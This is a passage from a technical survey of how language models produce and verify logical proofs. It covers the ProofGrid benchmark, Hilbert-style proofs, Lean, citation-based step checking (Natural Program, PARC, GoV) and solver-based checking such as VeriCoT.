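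The circuit problems are longer. Their premises describe how each gate in a logic circuit behaves when it works normally, and add that the circuit's output is wrong. The model has to prove that at least one gate is faulty. GPT-5.2 passed 87% of these with the forgiving checker and 12% with the strict one, which takes the notation literally. Its plans were mostly right, but most of its proofs contained slips in notation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou think that fine-tuning, or letting a model work as an agent, would probably reduce such slips, but they wanted to measure what the models could do without that help.

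### Replacing the rules with a solver

The combinatorial problems use a simpler language, NDL₀, which has no named rules. Each step gives a conclusion and up to five formulas that are supposed to entail it, and a solver checks whether they do. Before Arkoudas and Batzoglou imposed the limit of five, OpenAI's models tried to derive the goal from all the premises in one step.

Such a test can't justify a discharge, so NDL₀ keeps the "assume" blocks. The solver tests only the ordinary steps, and the block structure handles discharge.

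When models have almost no notation to get wrong, the gap between the two checkers shrinks to a few points for most of them. The remaining difficulty is finding the proof. Most of the leading models did well on long chains of implications, but none reached 40% on problems with a hidden counting argument. Those problems start from constraints such as "at least half of these statements are true" and "at most half of those are true", which are then rewritten using only "and", "or", "not" and "if", so the numbers disappear. No small group of the resulting formulas conflicts, and the contradiction appears only when one counts across all of them.

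Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered another kind of hidden structure in over a dozen of the 70 graph-coloring problems, where it identified that the formulas described a network whose connected points must have different colors. In one problem, it found four points that were all connected to each other, inferred that three colors were not enough, and used this to construct a proof by cases.

### Checking other proofs

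Gemini 3.1 Pro was also good at checking short proofs. It gave the right verdict and located the first error, if there was one, in 94% of 300 cases. GPT-4o did both in only 23%. When Arkoudas and Batzoglou scored only the verdict, GPT-4o was right 51% of the time, about the same as random guessing.

Long proofs with many suppositions were much harder for the models to check, though they are routine for a program. Four leading models checked 50 proofs of 720 to 987 lines, each with about 215 suppositions nested more than five deep on average. Nine of the proofs had an error. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, at 65%, but calling every proof correct would have scored 82%. On a set of flatter proofs, nearly all with at most 150 steps, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 96%. The two sets differ in both length and nesting, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from failing to track suppositions.

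### Where the proofs go wrong

For each failed proof, ProofGrid records the first error that the forgiving checker couldn't repair. Weaker models fail mostly on syntax, inventing notation that NDL doesn't have. The errors of stronger models are more often logical. These models cite a formula that isn't in the assumption base or apply a rule to formulas that don't fit it. The mix varies by model. On the circuit problems, Gemini 3.1 Pro misapplied rules but almost never cited an unavailable formula.

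GPT-5 made the first kind of error in a proof by cases. It needed to prove A and had the statement "not C, or A". The case where A holds needs no further proof. In the case where C is false, GPT-5 asserted A even though A was not a premise, a supposition or a derived result. It could have proved A correctly by supposing that A is false and deriving a contradiction from the premises.

Another failed case analysis was closer to correct. To prove q from "p₁ or p₂", DeepSeek's reasoning model derived q in the first case and a contradiction in the second, then applied the rule for cases. The rule requires both cases to end in the same formula, so even the lenient checker rejected the step. Anything follows from a contradiction, so adding q as one more line in the second case would have fixed the proof.

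ProofGrid has no separate category for errors in discharging, but some of its categories cover related errors. One is the malformed supposition, where a model writes "assume A_and_B", using the name for A & B without defining it. The checker then has no formula to discharge and can't form the conditional. Some models also open a supposition and leave the block empty. In the combinatorial task, models sometimes use an undefined name, usually one from a part of the proof that is no longer in scope.

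NDL leaves little room for other discharge errors, because the closing brace always discharges the supposition that opened the block. In a Suppes–Lemmon table, the writer has to remove the right number from the left column. ProofGrid doesn't test how reliably a model would do that.

### Steps that a model rejects when it sees them alone

Many of the logical errors are simple. In one proof, GPT-5.2 derived A15 from "A16 or A15". In another, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived A4 from "if A4, then A10" and A10, which is like concluding that it rained because the club cancelled the match. When prompted about these inferences separately, both models classified them as invalid.

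Arkoudas and Batzoglou tested whether models could recognize their own logical errors on the combinatorial problems. For nine leading models, they collected every proof with a logical error, took one faulty step from each, and asked the model that had written it whether the conclusion followed. The models rejected all 928 steps. On average, every model rated its own errors below 2 on a difficulty scale from 1 to 5. A model that rejected everything would also get a perfect score on this test, but these models supported their rejections with suitable counterexamples.

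The Epistemic Stability Index turns this into a score between 0 and 1. Let f be the fraction of a model's proofs that contain a step the model rejects when it sees the step alone. Then

ESI = 1 − log(1 + 5f) / log 6.

A model scores 1 if none of its proofs contain an inconsistent step and 0 if all of them do. Because the index uses a logarithm, the first few inconsistencies lower the score more than later ones. GPT-5.2 scored highest of the nine models, at 0.62, with an inconsistent step in 58 of its 300 proofs (f = 0.19). Gemini 2.5 Pro had 161 such proofs and scored 0.27.

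For GPT-5.2, the probability that a randomly chosen proof agrees with the model's separate judgments is 81%. The paper wrongly gives it as 62% because it reads the index as a probability, although the logarithm changes the scale. The raw counts are easier to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed about 84 of the 300 problems, and in 61 of those failures the proof contained a step that the model labeled wrong when asked.

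This suggests that showing a model its own steps one at a time could be an easy way to check them. It works only if each step can be understood without the rest of the proof, as a line of a Suppes–Lemmon table can. However, the test covered only faulty steps, so it didn't measure how often a model would reject a correct one. Models often rejected correct work in the proof-checking tasks, where DeepSeek-V3 rejected all 247 of the correct combinatorial proofs it was given.

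Models also check proofs inconsistently, whereas a program applies the same rule every time. GPT-5 correctly objected to one proof because "assume B_hyp" named no formula, but missed the same mistake in another.

### Proofs with citations but no discharge

It is possible to do without suppositions altogether. A Hilbert system has a few axioms and usually one rule, modus ponens. Each line is an axiom, a premise, or the result of applying the rule to two earlier lines. Xia, Atrey and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?*, trained small models to write such proofs. Their system has two axioms, in which any formulas can replace A, B and C:

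1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

Their worked example is the refund argument. Their format doesn't include the left column below, but a program can compute it by merging the cited lines' sets.

| Assumption set | Line | Formula | Justification |
|---|---|---|---|
| {} | 1 | (Q → R) → (P → (Q → R)) | Axiom 1 |
| {2} | 2 | Q → R | Premise |
| {2} | 3 | P → (Q → R) | 1, 2, modus ponens |
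| {} | 4 | (P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R)) | Axiom 2 |
| {2} | 5 | (P → Q) → (P → R) | 4, 3, modus ponens |
| {6} | 6 | P → Q | Premise |
| {2, 6} | 7 | P → R | 5, 6, modus ponens |

"It rains" appears only as the "if" part of longer formulas, never on its own line. The proof discharges no assumptions, so the citations alone determine every assumption set. The bookkeeping is as simple as possible, but the proof is harder to follow than the six-line version.

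Xia and colleagues generated their training data by working backwards from a random goal g. They chose a random formula f and replaced g with two new goals, f and f → g, from which modus ponens yields g. They repeated this step and treated the remaining goals as premises. To stop the models from memorizing particular formulas, they also replaced the letters in a proof with random longer formulas, which keeps the proof valid. They call this template transformation.

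They fine-tuned two Llama 3 models, with 8 billion and 1 billion parameters, on 9,000 proofs and compared them with GPT-4o, whose prompt contained one to nine examples. The table shows the percentage of correct proofs by depth, which is roughly the number of inferences that build on one another.

| Model | Depth 7 | Depth 10 | Depth 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples | 67 | 48 | 26 |
| Llama 8B, fine-tuned | 78 | 40 | 28 |
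| Llama 8B, fine-tuned with template transformation | 98 | 66 | 32 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned | 52 | 30 | 2 |
| Llama 1B, fine-tuned with template transformation | 54 | 30 | 4 |

Without fine-tuning, the Llama models produced almost no valid proofs. Fine-tuning made the larger one more accurate than GPT-4o at every depth. Its accuracy still fell from 98% at depth 7 to 32% at depth 13, although it had trained on all the depths in that range. Each depth had 50 test problems, so the differences at depth 13 amount to only a few proofs.

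Xia and colleagues chose a Hilbert system because they expected a minimal set of rules to be easier for a model to learn. ProofGrid's results suggest that such a system is harder for models without special training. ProofGrid's 200 Hilbert problems are smaller on average than its short-proof problems, which use NDL. Under lenient grading, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14% of the Hilbert problems and 99% of the short-proof problems. GPT-5.2 solved 39% and 98%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 71% and 99%.

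One problem is to prove "if A, then not not A". With suppositions, the proof takes three lines: suppose A, add the double negation, and discharge the supposition. Of ten leading models, only Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2 found a Hilbert proof, in 9 and 25 steps. The two proof systems also differ in their other rules and connectives, so the lack of discharge may not explain the whole gap. Still, giving up suppositions to simplify the bookkeeping seems to make the proofs much harder to write.

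### Lean as an alternative

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which users state theorems and write proofs for a small trusted core to check. Its library, Mathlib, contains a large body of existing mathematics. The refund argument in Lean is:

```
theorem refund (P Q R : Prop)
    (h1 : P → Q) (h2 : Q → R) : P → R := by
  intro p
  exact h2 (h1 p)
```

At each point in a proof, Lean keeps a local context, which lists the hypotheses in force, and a goal, which is the statement still to prove. *From Sorry to QED* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a proof state as this pair. Together they form a sequent. When the goal is P → R, the command "intro p" supposes P by moving it into the context, which leaves R as the goal. This is conditional proof worked backwards from the conclusion. Once the proof establishes R, Lean discharges P automatically. The local context serves as the assumption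 set, although, like the scope in Fitch's layout, it can include hypotheses that the proof never uses.

A Lean theorem can also depend on axioms that appear neither in its statement nor in the local context. The command "#print axioms" lists every axiom the theorem depends on, directly or through lemmas. Ordinary mathematics in Lean needs at most three standard axioms, one of which is a version of the axiom of choice. If any part of the proof contains "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing argument, the list also includes sorryAx. Like an assumption set, the list contains what the theorem ultimately depends on and leaves out the intermediate lemmas. The theorem's own premises, such as the two refund policies, appear in its statement instead.

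In November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to the newsletter Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof, which was 17 million lines of Lean, as correct the next day after several independent checks, according to their *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Michael Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), reported further computer checks, which also confirmed a later version of 76,000 lines. No person could check 17 million lines by reading them, but someone who trusts Lean's core needs only to confirm that the theorem's statement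 expresses the hypothesis and check the list of axioms.

Models still often fail to complete much shorter Lean proofs. Chen and colleagues collected 30 analysis and algebra problems that were difficult for automated provers, and five automated systems together solved only nine. The usual obstacle was a missing detail. In one example, about a function f and its derivative, a model's draft had the right three-part structure but didn't prove that f(0) = 0. It also used the fundamental theorem of calculus without showing that the derivative was continuous, measurable and integrable, as Lean's library requires. A mathematician writing on paper would deal with these side conditions in a few words.

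Chen and colleagues built MathEye, a system that keeps such drafts. It replaces each failed piece with "sorry", checks the rest, and works out how the gaps depend on one another. It then asks a mathematician to confirm the smallest set of claims that would complete the proof. With this help, it solved 28 of the 30 problems, and tracing the dependencies cut the number of questions by 55%. Lean has not proved the claims the mathematician confirms, so in a Suppes–Lemmon table each would be one more assumption that the theorem rests on.

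Arkoudas and Batzoglou give several reasons for not using Lean in their tests. Lean is too large to teach in a short prompt, so scores depend partly on how much Lean was in a model's training data. The checking tools are often tied to particular versions. A typical Lean proof is a series of commands that leaves much of the argument implicit. The Riemann proof weakens the first objection for the strongest models, but it still applies to small ones, such as the 7-billion-parameter model discussed later, which failed when asked to write Lean directly.

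The last objection matters most to someone who wants to read the reasoning as well as check it. The command "exact h2 (h1 p)" completes the refund proof without stating that the club cancels the match. A reader has to run Lean to see the intermediate statements and the hypotheses behind them, or else reconstruct them. A table shows them, which makes it the better choice for an argument of a few dozen lines in simple logic, but an argument that uses calculus needs Lean's library.

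## Does citing premises in ordinary language make errors easier to find?

A model can also reason in English and cite the earlier steps that each step uses. A language model, rather than a program, then checks whether each step follows from those it cites. This avoids translating sentences into formulas, but the check is no longer certain. The systems in this section record cited steps, like the right-hand column of a Suppes–Lemmon table, but not assumption sets.

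### Natural Program

*Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang and colleagues, 2023) introduced an early format of this kind, called Natural Program. A prompt asks the model to number the facts in a question and to begin each reasoning step with the numbers of the statements it uses. In an example from a poster by Ling and colleagues, a park has 53 maple trees (#1) and will have 64 after workers plant more (#2). The first reasoning step, #5, begins "(by #2 #1)" and calculates 64 − 53 = 11. The question also gets a number, which the final step cites, although a question can't be true or false and so can't be a premise in the logical sense.

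A second prompt checks step #5 by showing the model only that step and the two facts it cites, then asking whether the reasoning is correct. Ling and colleagues limited the prompt this way because GPT-3.5, their main test model, judged almost every solution correct when it saw the whole solution. On six tasks, each with 50 correct and 50 faulty examples, it accepted 97% of the correct examples but caught only 7% of the faulty ones. With Natural Program and a separate check of each step, it accepted 85% of the correct examples and caught 54% of the faulty ones. Overall accuracy rose from 52% to 69%.

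That comparison changed both the format of the solutions and the context given to the model. A second experiment kept the format and the step-by-step checks, and varied only the context. Accuracy was 57% when the prompt included everything before the step and 69% when it included only the cited statements. Both prompts also included a worked example of a check. Without the example, accuracy with only the cited statements was 53%, so a short context was not enough by itself. The method also failed on the task of joining the last letters of several words. Each step in that task depends on all the steps before it, so none can be left out, and the model caught 6% of the errors.

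Finding more errors didn't produce more correct answers. The model wrote ten solutions to each problem, discarded those with a rejected step, and took a majority vote among the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on four of the six tasks, from *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. GSM8K contains grade-school word problems and MATH contains competition problems.

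| Task | Plain chain of thought | Natural Program, no check | Natural Program, checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.62 | 87.05 | 86.01 |
| MATH | 35.93 | 36.75 | 36.48 |
| Dates | 69.97 | 72.49 | 71.45 |
| Last letters | 81.60 | 92.98 | 92.60 |

Checking lowered answer accuracy slightly on all six tasks, partly because it removed solutions that reached the right answer through a faulty step. A check for sound reasoning should remove those solutions, so answer accuracy is a poor measure of whether it works.

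### Premise-augmented reasoning chains

Natural Program requires the model to write in a special format. In *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs*, Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues (2025) instead start from a finished solution and ask a model which earlier steps each step depends on. They call the result a premise-augmented reasoning chain (PARC). Its premises correspond to the cited lines in a proof table.

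They define these as the necessary and sufficient earlier steps. Let F(s | P) be 1 if one can verify step s from the set of steps P, and 0 if not. P must satisfy two conditions:

- F(s | P) = 1
- F(s | P − {p}) = 0 for every step p in P

P therefore has to be enough to verify the step, and to contain nothing it could do without.

More than one set can meet the definition. In the refund proof, the cited lines and the assumption set of "the club refunds the tickets" both meet the two conditions. Which one a model should name depends on how large a step the checker will accept. Mukherjee and colleagues had a similar problem when they asked models about one pair of steps at a time, because the models often named steps that supported the current one only indirectly. Asking for all the cited steps at once usually gave more accurate lists and took fewer queries.

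To test error detection, the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B to solve problems from four mathematics datasets and GPT-4o to insert errors into some of the correct solutions. OpenAI's o1-preview supplied the reference citations and error labels. Two of the researchers reviewed 71 samples and found problems with the citations in four and with the error labels in five, so the reference data are mostly reliable.

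The table gives the percentage of steps that each model labeled correctly. With "full context", the prompt contained the whole solution up to the step. With "cited steps", the model first chose the citations itself and then judged the step against them.

| Model | GSM8K, full context | GSM8K, cited steps | MATH, full context | MATH, cited steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 68.5 | 79.8 | 66.5 | 76.5 |
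| Qwen 2.5 72B | 63.1 | 80.6 | 67.5 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71.4 | 81.9 | 69.8 | 75.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 58.6 | 64.5 | 60.2 | 54.9 |

The larger models improved because they caught more errors, though they usually also rejected more of the correct steps. On MATH, the smallest model lost more by rejecting correct steps than it gained by catching errors. On GSM8K its average rose, but its accuracy on solutions with correct answers fell from 92% to 65%.

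Inserted errors were easier to find than natural ones. GPT-4o, using cited steps on GSM8K, labeled 87% of the steps correctly in solutions with inserted errors, but only 65% in solutions that Llama got wrong on its own. Tests that rely on inserted errors probably make these methods look better than they are.

### Steps that inherit an error

PARC distinguishes an original mistake from an accumulation error, which is a step that is valid in itself but depends on a faulty earlier step. Suppose a club sold 40 adult tickets at £6 and 25 child tickets at £4, and now refunds the money but keeps a £1 fee per ticket. A model works out the refund in five steps:

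| Step | Calculation | Cited steps | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Adult tickets: 40 × 6 = £240 | none | Correct |
| 2 | Child tickets: 25 × 4 = £90 | none | Error |
| 3 | Total sales: 240 + 90 = £330 | 1, 2 | Accumulation error |
| 4 | Fees: 40 + 25 = £65 | none | Correct |
| 5 | Refund: 330 − 65 = £265 | 3, 4 | Accumulation error |

The child tickets brought in £100, so the refund should be £275. The arithmetic in steps 3 and 5 is correct, but both use the wrong £90. Step 4 comes after the mistake but doesn't depend on it, so it is still correct. Earlier datasets typically ignored everything after the first error, which would discard step 4 as well. With the citations, a reader can see that only steps 2, 3 and 5 need correcting.

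PARC finds these errors in two stages. A model first judges each step, checking the arithmetic in isolation and the logic against the cited steps. A program then follows the citations and relabels any valid step that depends on a faulty one. Step 5 doesn't cite step 2, but it inherits the error through step 3.

An assumption column would give the same result. If step 2 is treated as an assumption, the number 2 appears in the assumption sets of steps 3 and 5 but not those of steps 1 and 4. Like the column, the label describes what a statement depends on, not whether it is true. For example, "The club refunds less than £300" is true, but it would be labelled an accumulation error if it cited step 5.

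Without PARC, models rarely notice accumulation errors, which a step inherits from earlier steps. On GSM8K solutions with wrong answers, GPT-4o identified 13% of accumulation errors with the full context and 45% with PARC, while Llama 3.1 70B went from 12% to 58%. PARC helped less with original errors, where GPT-4o went from 48% to 55% and Llama from 61% to 75%.

The biggest improvement was therefore in the part of the work that PARC gives to a program. This is a good reason to record citations, but it is not much evidence about whether a short context makes models better judges. A program can't trace an error that the model missed. Replacing the models' citations with the reference ones did not raise detection of accumulation errors, so wrong citations were probably not the main cause of the remaining misses.

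### How accurately do models name the cited steps?

In Mukherjee and colleagues' tests, models were more likely to cite too many premises than too few. On GSM8K, GPT-4o had 94% recall (the share of the reference citations that it found) and 86% precision (the share of its own citations that were in the reference). On MATH, it had 90% recall and 69% precision, while Llama 3.1 8B had 82% recall and 51% precision.

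Newer models do better when someone else has written the steps. Liu, Fu and Wu (2026), in *Diagnostic Analysis for Large Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine models on 2,417 questions that require several facts in sequence, such as finding a person's birthplace and then that town's mayor. Given the correct sub-questions and answers, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an F1 score of 0.994 at naming the dependencies, and GPT-5 had 0.986. F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. Two models with 8 billion parameters scored about 0.80, partly because they copied the example in the prompt. With a different prompt, one of them scored about 0.92.

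The task was harder when the models also had to write the steps. Claude then recovered 89% of the reference dependencies, GPT-5 81% and Llama 3.1 8B 34%. Some of this drop may reflect reasonable solutions that divided the question differently from the reference. But recovery also fell as the reasoning got longer, from 78% on two-step questions to 34% on four-step questions for Llama 3.1 70B.

The smaller models often did not connect the final answer to the step that supported it. Llama 3.1 70B more often cited an early step for the final answer, skipping the one in between. In the refund proof, this would mean citing the rain instead of the cancellation as the reason for the refund.

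Some citation errors can be detected without judgment. The instructions in *DAG-Math* (2025) require each cited step to exist and come earlier, as a proof checker does. A model can also look for structural faults, but less reliably than a program. Bąba (2026), in *On the LLM Verification for Argument Graph Generation*, inserted structural faults, including circular support, into diagrams of arguments. A model reviewer found nearly all of them, but it also flagged almost one in ten correct diagrams and sometimes gave different verdicts on identical inputs. Bąba recommends running exact checks first.

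A correct citation also doesn't guarantee that the model used the cited statement. In *Interventional Grounding Audits*, Nakamura (2026) replaced a word in the premises of 50 simple logic problems with an invented one and ran GPT-4o again to see which steps changed. In 30 cases, a step mentioned a premise but its conclusion stayed the same after the change. This is limited evidence that the model didn't use the premise, because the same conclusion can still follow. If the same new word replaces "wumpus" in both "Alex is a wumpus" and "every wumpus is a tumpus", a model that uses both premises will still conclude that "Alex is a tumpus". Nakamura acknowledges this limitation. The steps did change in response to all 150 premises that determined the wording of their conclusions.

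### Does the checker need citations at all?

Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) agree in *Graph of Verification* that a model should check a solution piece by piece, but they consider it risky to extract citations from prose. Their method, GoV, lets the user choose how large each piece is and how much of the earlier solution the model sees.

The first test used small pieces with almost no context. The solutions started with a row of numbers and added each pair of neighbors to make the next row, until one number remained. For each addition, the model saw only that equation. With eight starting numbers, which need 28 additions, Qwen 2.5 72B's score rose from 49.5 to 98.1. The score combines accuracy on correct solutions with accuracy at finding the first error in faulty ones. The task is close to ideal for separate checks because each equation contains everything needed to verify it. The test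 also altered only the sums. A model that saw only the equation would not have noticed a number copied incorrectly from the row above.

For ordinary written solutions, Fang and colleagues instead had the model judge one paragraph at a time, showing it every earlier paragraph it had approved, with no citations. The table shows the same score for MATH problems in ProcessBench, a collection of solutions in which people have marked the first error.

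| Model | Whole solution at once | PARC | GoV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 34.6 | 43.3 | 55.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 49.4 | 66.5 | 72.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 60.7 | 66.5 | 75.2 |

Fang and colleagues attribute GoV's lead over PARC to unreliable citations, but their comparison can't establish this. The two methods also divide solutions differently, and PARC's scores came from its developers' public response to reviewers because the code was not yet available. The comparison does show that a checker can gain a lot by judging one piece at a time, even if it still sees all the earlier text.

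The Natural Program experiment suggests the opposite, since GPT-3.5 did better when given only the cited statements, with everything else unchanged. PARC's full-context baseline also judged one step at a time and did worse, although PARC changed the questions as well as the context. None of these experiments used a leading model from 2026, so it isn't clear whether a stronger judge would still benefit from less context.

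Separate checks also cost more. On 400 GSM8K solutions, GoV cost $0.36 with Qwen 2.5 32B, compared with $0.10 for checking each solution in one pass. On the number problems, GoV cost almost ten times as much as checking in one pass.

### How well do models judge a single step?

In one of Fang and colleagues' examples, a man buys snowshoes for six dogs with four legs each, and the solution treats each pair as covering one leg instead of two. The model approved the solution when checking it all at once, but found the error when checking it paragraph by paragraph. Natural Program's checker missed a similar misreading. A girl has 10 quarters and 17 pennies, and the question is about her pennies, meaning the coins. The model's first step converted the quarters into pennies and got a total of 267. The arithmetic is correct, and the checker accepted the step.

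*Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer models, all small or inexpensive, on PRMBench, which asks a model to judge each step of a solution. The models labeled 70% to 82% of the steps correctly. They located the first error 71% to 77% of the time in solutions with logically invalid steps, but only 48% to 59% of the time for a group of problems that includes missing conditions. Telling the models the correct final answer made no consistent difference.

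The leading models in ProofGrid did better, rejecting all of their own faulty steps when shown each one alone. This is probably partly because steps in prose leave the judge more to interpret than ProofGrid's formulas do, but the models also differed.

### What a wrong citation does

The main argument for citations is that they let the judge ignore irrelevant text, but the judge then depends on the citations being right. In one of Natural Program's test problems, it rained 0.81 inches in March and 0.35 inches less in April. GPT-3.5 correctly calculated 0.81 − 0.35 = 0.46 but cited only the second fact. The judge rejected the step because the cited premise didn't include 0.81. That rejection is useful for finding incomplete citations, but it is a false alarm for someone looking for faulty reasoning.

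Mukherjee and colleagues therefore consider recall the most important measure, and argue that an extra citation doesn't make a step harder to verify. This is true, but an extra citation can make a bad step look good. Suppose a model writes, "It is raining, and the club refunds tickets for cancelled matches, so it will refund the tickets." This argument omits the club's policy of cancelling matches when it rains. If the list of citations also includes that policy from elsewhere in the solution, the judge can fill the gap and approve the step.

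An extra citation can also make the program label a correct step as an error. If step 4 of the ticket calculation cited step 2 as well as the facts in the problem, the program would label the correct fee total an accumulation error. This could happen often, since GPT-4o's precision on MATH was 69%, meaning that about three in ten of its citations were not in the reference.

The list of cited premises may also be deliberately incomplete. Natural Program allows a step to use common knowledge, such as the fact that November has 30 days, without citing it, and leaves the judge to decide whether the fact is right. Uncited premises are much harder to identify in expert work.

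### Later uses of the citations

Citations can help a person read a long solution even when the automatic judge is unreliable. *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) presents ReasonDiag, a tool that finds citations with PARC's method, checks facts on the web and tests logical steps with a solver. It displays the steps as connected circles. A red fill marks a likely error, and a red outline marks a step that depends on one. In one session, a mathematics student clicked on the final answer of a 97-step calculation and followed the red path back to a subtraction in which the model had failed to borrow from the thousands.

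On 13 annotated chains of thought, ReasonDiag found 80% of the faulty sentences, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5, given a simple prompt asking for a yes-or-no verdict on each sentence, found 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of those it flagged were faulty. Sixteen users rated ReasonDiag 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating errors, but the study didn't measure whether they found more errors than they would have in plain text.

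In another of its test cases, DeepSeek-R1's chain of thought on a baseball question included some recalled statistics with the words "but I'm not sure". Later steps repeated them as established facts, with no new evidence. The citations let the user trace the statistics back to the uncertain recollection. An assumption column would have listed that recollection beside every line that depended on it.

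CRAFT, a system by Ling, Liu and colleagues, uses citations to combine solutions. It generates five solutions to a problem, removes steps with unusual vocabulary, and turns each solution into a graph that links steps to the steps they depend on. It then merges the graphs, giving each link its average score across the five solutions, with zero where the link is absent, and drops links that average below 0.3. A link that appears in only one solution can average at most 0.2, so CRAFT always drops it. Finally, a model writes a new solution that follows the merged graph.

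On olympiad problems, GPT-5.4-nano answered 63% correctly with CRAFT, 58% with a majority vote among sampled answers, and 44% with a single chain of thought. In separate runs to test the effect of removing each part, the full system scored 60.6%, compared with 58.1% when it started from one solution and 55.3% without the graph. Removing either part therefore left most of the gain over a single chain of thought. Ling, Liu and colleagues warn that merging solutions that share a mistake can reinforce it.

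*Beyond Answer Voting* (2026) lines up similar steps from several solutions and asks a model to examine the points where they disagree. When extracting the dependency graphs, the model returns only step numbers and the steps each one depends on, and a program copies the original text. This prevents the model from correcting a mistake that the check is supposed to find.

### No way to discharge a supposition

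None of these formats has a step for discharging a supposition. In the six-line refund proof in ordinary English, line 3 is "suppose it rains" and line 6 is "if it rains, the club refunds the tickets". If a PARC checker reads line 3 as a factual claim on a dry day, it will label the line an error because it isn't raining. The program will then follow the citations and label lines 4, 5 and 6 accumulation errors, although line 6 is correct. More accurate citations wouldn't help, because line 6 is right to cite the supposition.

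If the checker accepts line 3, it will also accept a solution that stops at line 5 without discharging the supposition. This problem seldom appears in the experiments above because most of them use calculations or chains of facts, which rarely need suppositions.

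## Can each line be translated into logic and checked by a solver?

A solver checks steps by fixed rules, unlike a language model that judges them in English, but it works only on formulas, so each sentence must first be translated into logic. In most of the systems below, a language model translates the sentences and a program checks the result. These systems usually record the premises or steps behind a conclusion, but not a separate assumption set for each line.

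### From a sentence to a verdict

Checking a step this way takes three operations:

1. Translate the sentence into a formula.
2. Collect the formulas it is supposed to rest on, which may be the lines it cites or everything established so far.
3. Run the entailment test: the step follows if those formulas can't all be true while the new one is false.

Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VERICOT*, give an example about benefits. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob. A document states that a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for benefits, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. One step of the model's answer is that Charlie is at most 18 in that year, which becomes

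age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18.

An earlier step supplies birthYear(charlie) = 2005. The solver adds the opposite of the new formula, age(charlie, 2023) > 18, and searches for a way to make all the formulas true. It finds one easily, for example by setting Charlie's age to 40, because nothing in the formulas connects ages with birth years. The step needs a hidden premise, a statement that it relies on but doesn't mention:

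for every person x and year y, age(x, y) ≤ y − birthYear(x).

With this premise, Charlie's age can't exceed 2023 − 2005 = 18. The formulas can no longer all be true, so the step follows.

If a step doesn't follow from the earlier formulas, a second test shows whether they rule it out. The solver adds the new formula, rather than its negation, to the earlier ones. If the formulas can't all be true together, the step contradicts the earlier ones. Otherwise, the earlier formulas neither prove nor disprove the step.

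The collected formulas must also be checked for consistency, because any step would pass if they contradicted each other. *Sequent-Prover* (2026), which trains models to use a solver, therefore counts a claim as proved only if the formulas behind it can all be true together.

Some systems test only for contradiction, which is a much weaker check. *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses it for puzzles about, say, which person owns which pet. If the clues so far allow either Alice or Bob to own the cat, the program accepts a guess that Alice does. Usmanova and colleagues acknowledge that a fabricated claim can pass this way. Their system still solved 12 of 14 puzzles with Claude Haiku, and all 14 when the program also suggested which unknown to work on next. In a separate comparison, the suggestions alone gave 100% and the check alone gave 72%, so the check was not the main reason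 for the success.

### How VeriCoT supplies missing premises

Feng and colleagues' system, VeriCoT, runs the entailment and contradiction tests on every step of a chain of thought. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translates each step into logic, reusing the symbols from earlier steps where it can. If those symbols can't express the step, the model defines new ones and tries again, up to three times. The solver, Z3, handles arithmetic as well as logic.

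When the established formulas neither prove nor contradict a step, the model proposes premises from the question, the source document or common sense. VeriCoT translates these into logic, discards any that contradict the established formulas, and tests whether the step follows from those formulas and the remaining premises. The table shows the premises it adds in Charlie's case. The assumption sets in the third column are included for comparison, and VeriCoT doesn't produce them.

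| Step | Premise added | Assumption set | VeriCoT's premise list so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Charlie was born in 2005 and lives with his parent Bob | A: the same statement, from the question | {A} | {A} |
| 2. Charlie is at most 18 in 2023 | B: the rule about ages, from common sense | {A, B} | {A, B} |
| 3. A child of 18 or under who lives with a parent qualifies | C: a child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies, from the document | {C} | {A, B, C} |
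| 4. Charlie qualifies | none | {A, B, C} | {A, B, C} |

VeriCoT keeps one list of premises for the whole chain. If every step passes, each one follows from that list, but the list doesn't show which premises a particular step needs. For example, step 3 would still be supported if Charlie's birth year were wrong, which readers can see from the step's assumption set but not from VeriCoT's list. VeriCoT also never removes premises from the list, so it has no equivalent of discharging an assumption.

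A solver could recover something close to the assumption set. When formulas can't all be true together, many solvers can report an unsat core, which is a subset of those formulas that is still contradictory. If the solver received only the premises and the negation of step 3, the core would contain premise C and that negation. A core can still include formulas the proof doesn't need, and a step may have more than one core.

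A step can fail in three ways:

- **Contradiction:** the established formulas rule the step out, as they would if step 4 said that Charlie does not qualify.
- **Ungrounded:** VeriCoT finds no acceptable premises that would make the step follow. Step 3 would get this verdict if the document didn't contain the benefits rule.
- **Untranslatable:** the model can't express the step in the logic that VeriCoT supports, or keeps making syntax errors.

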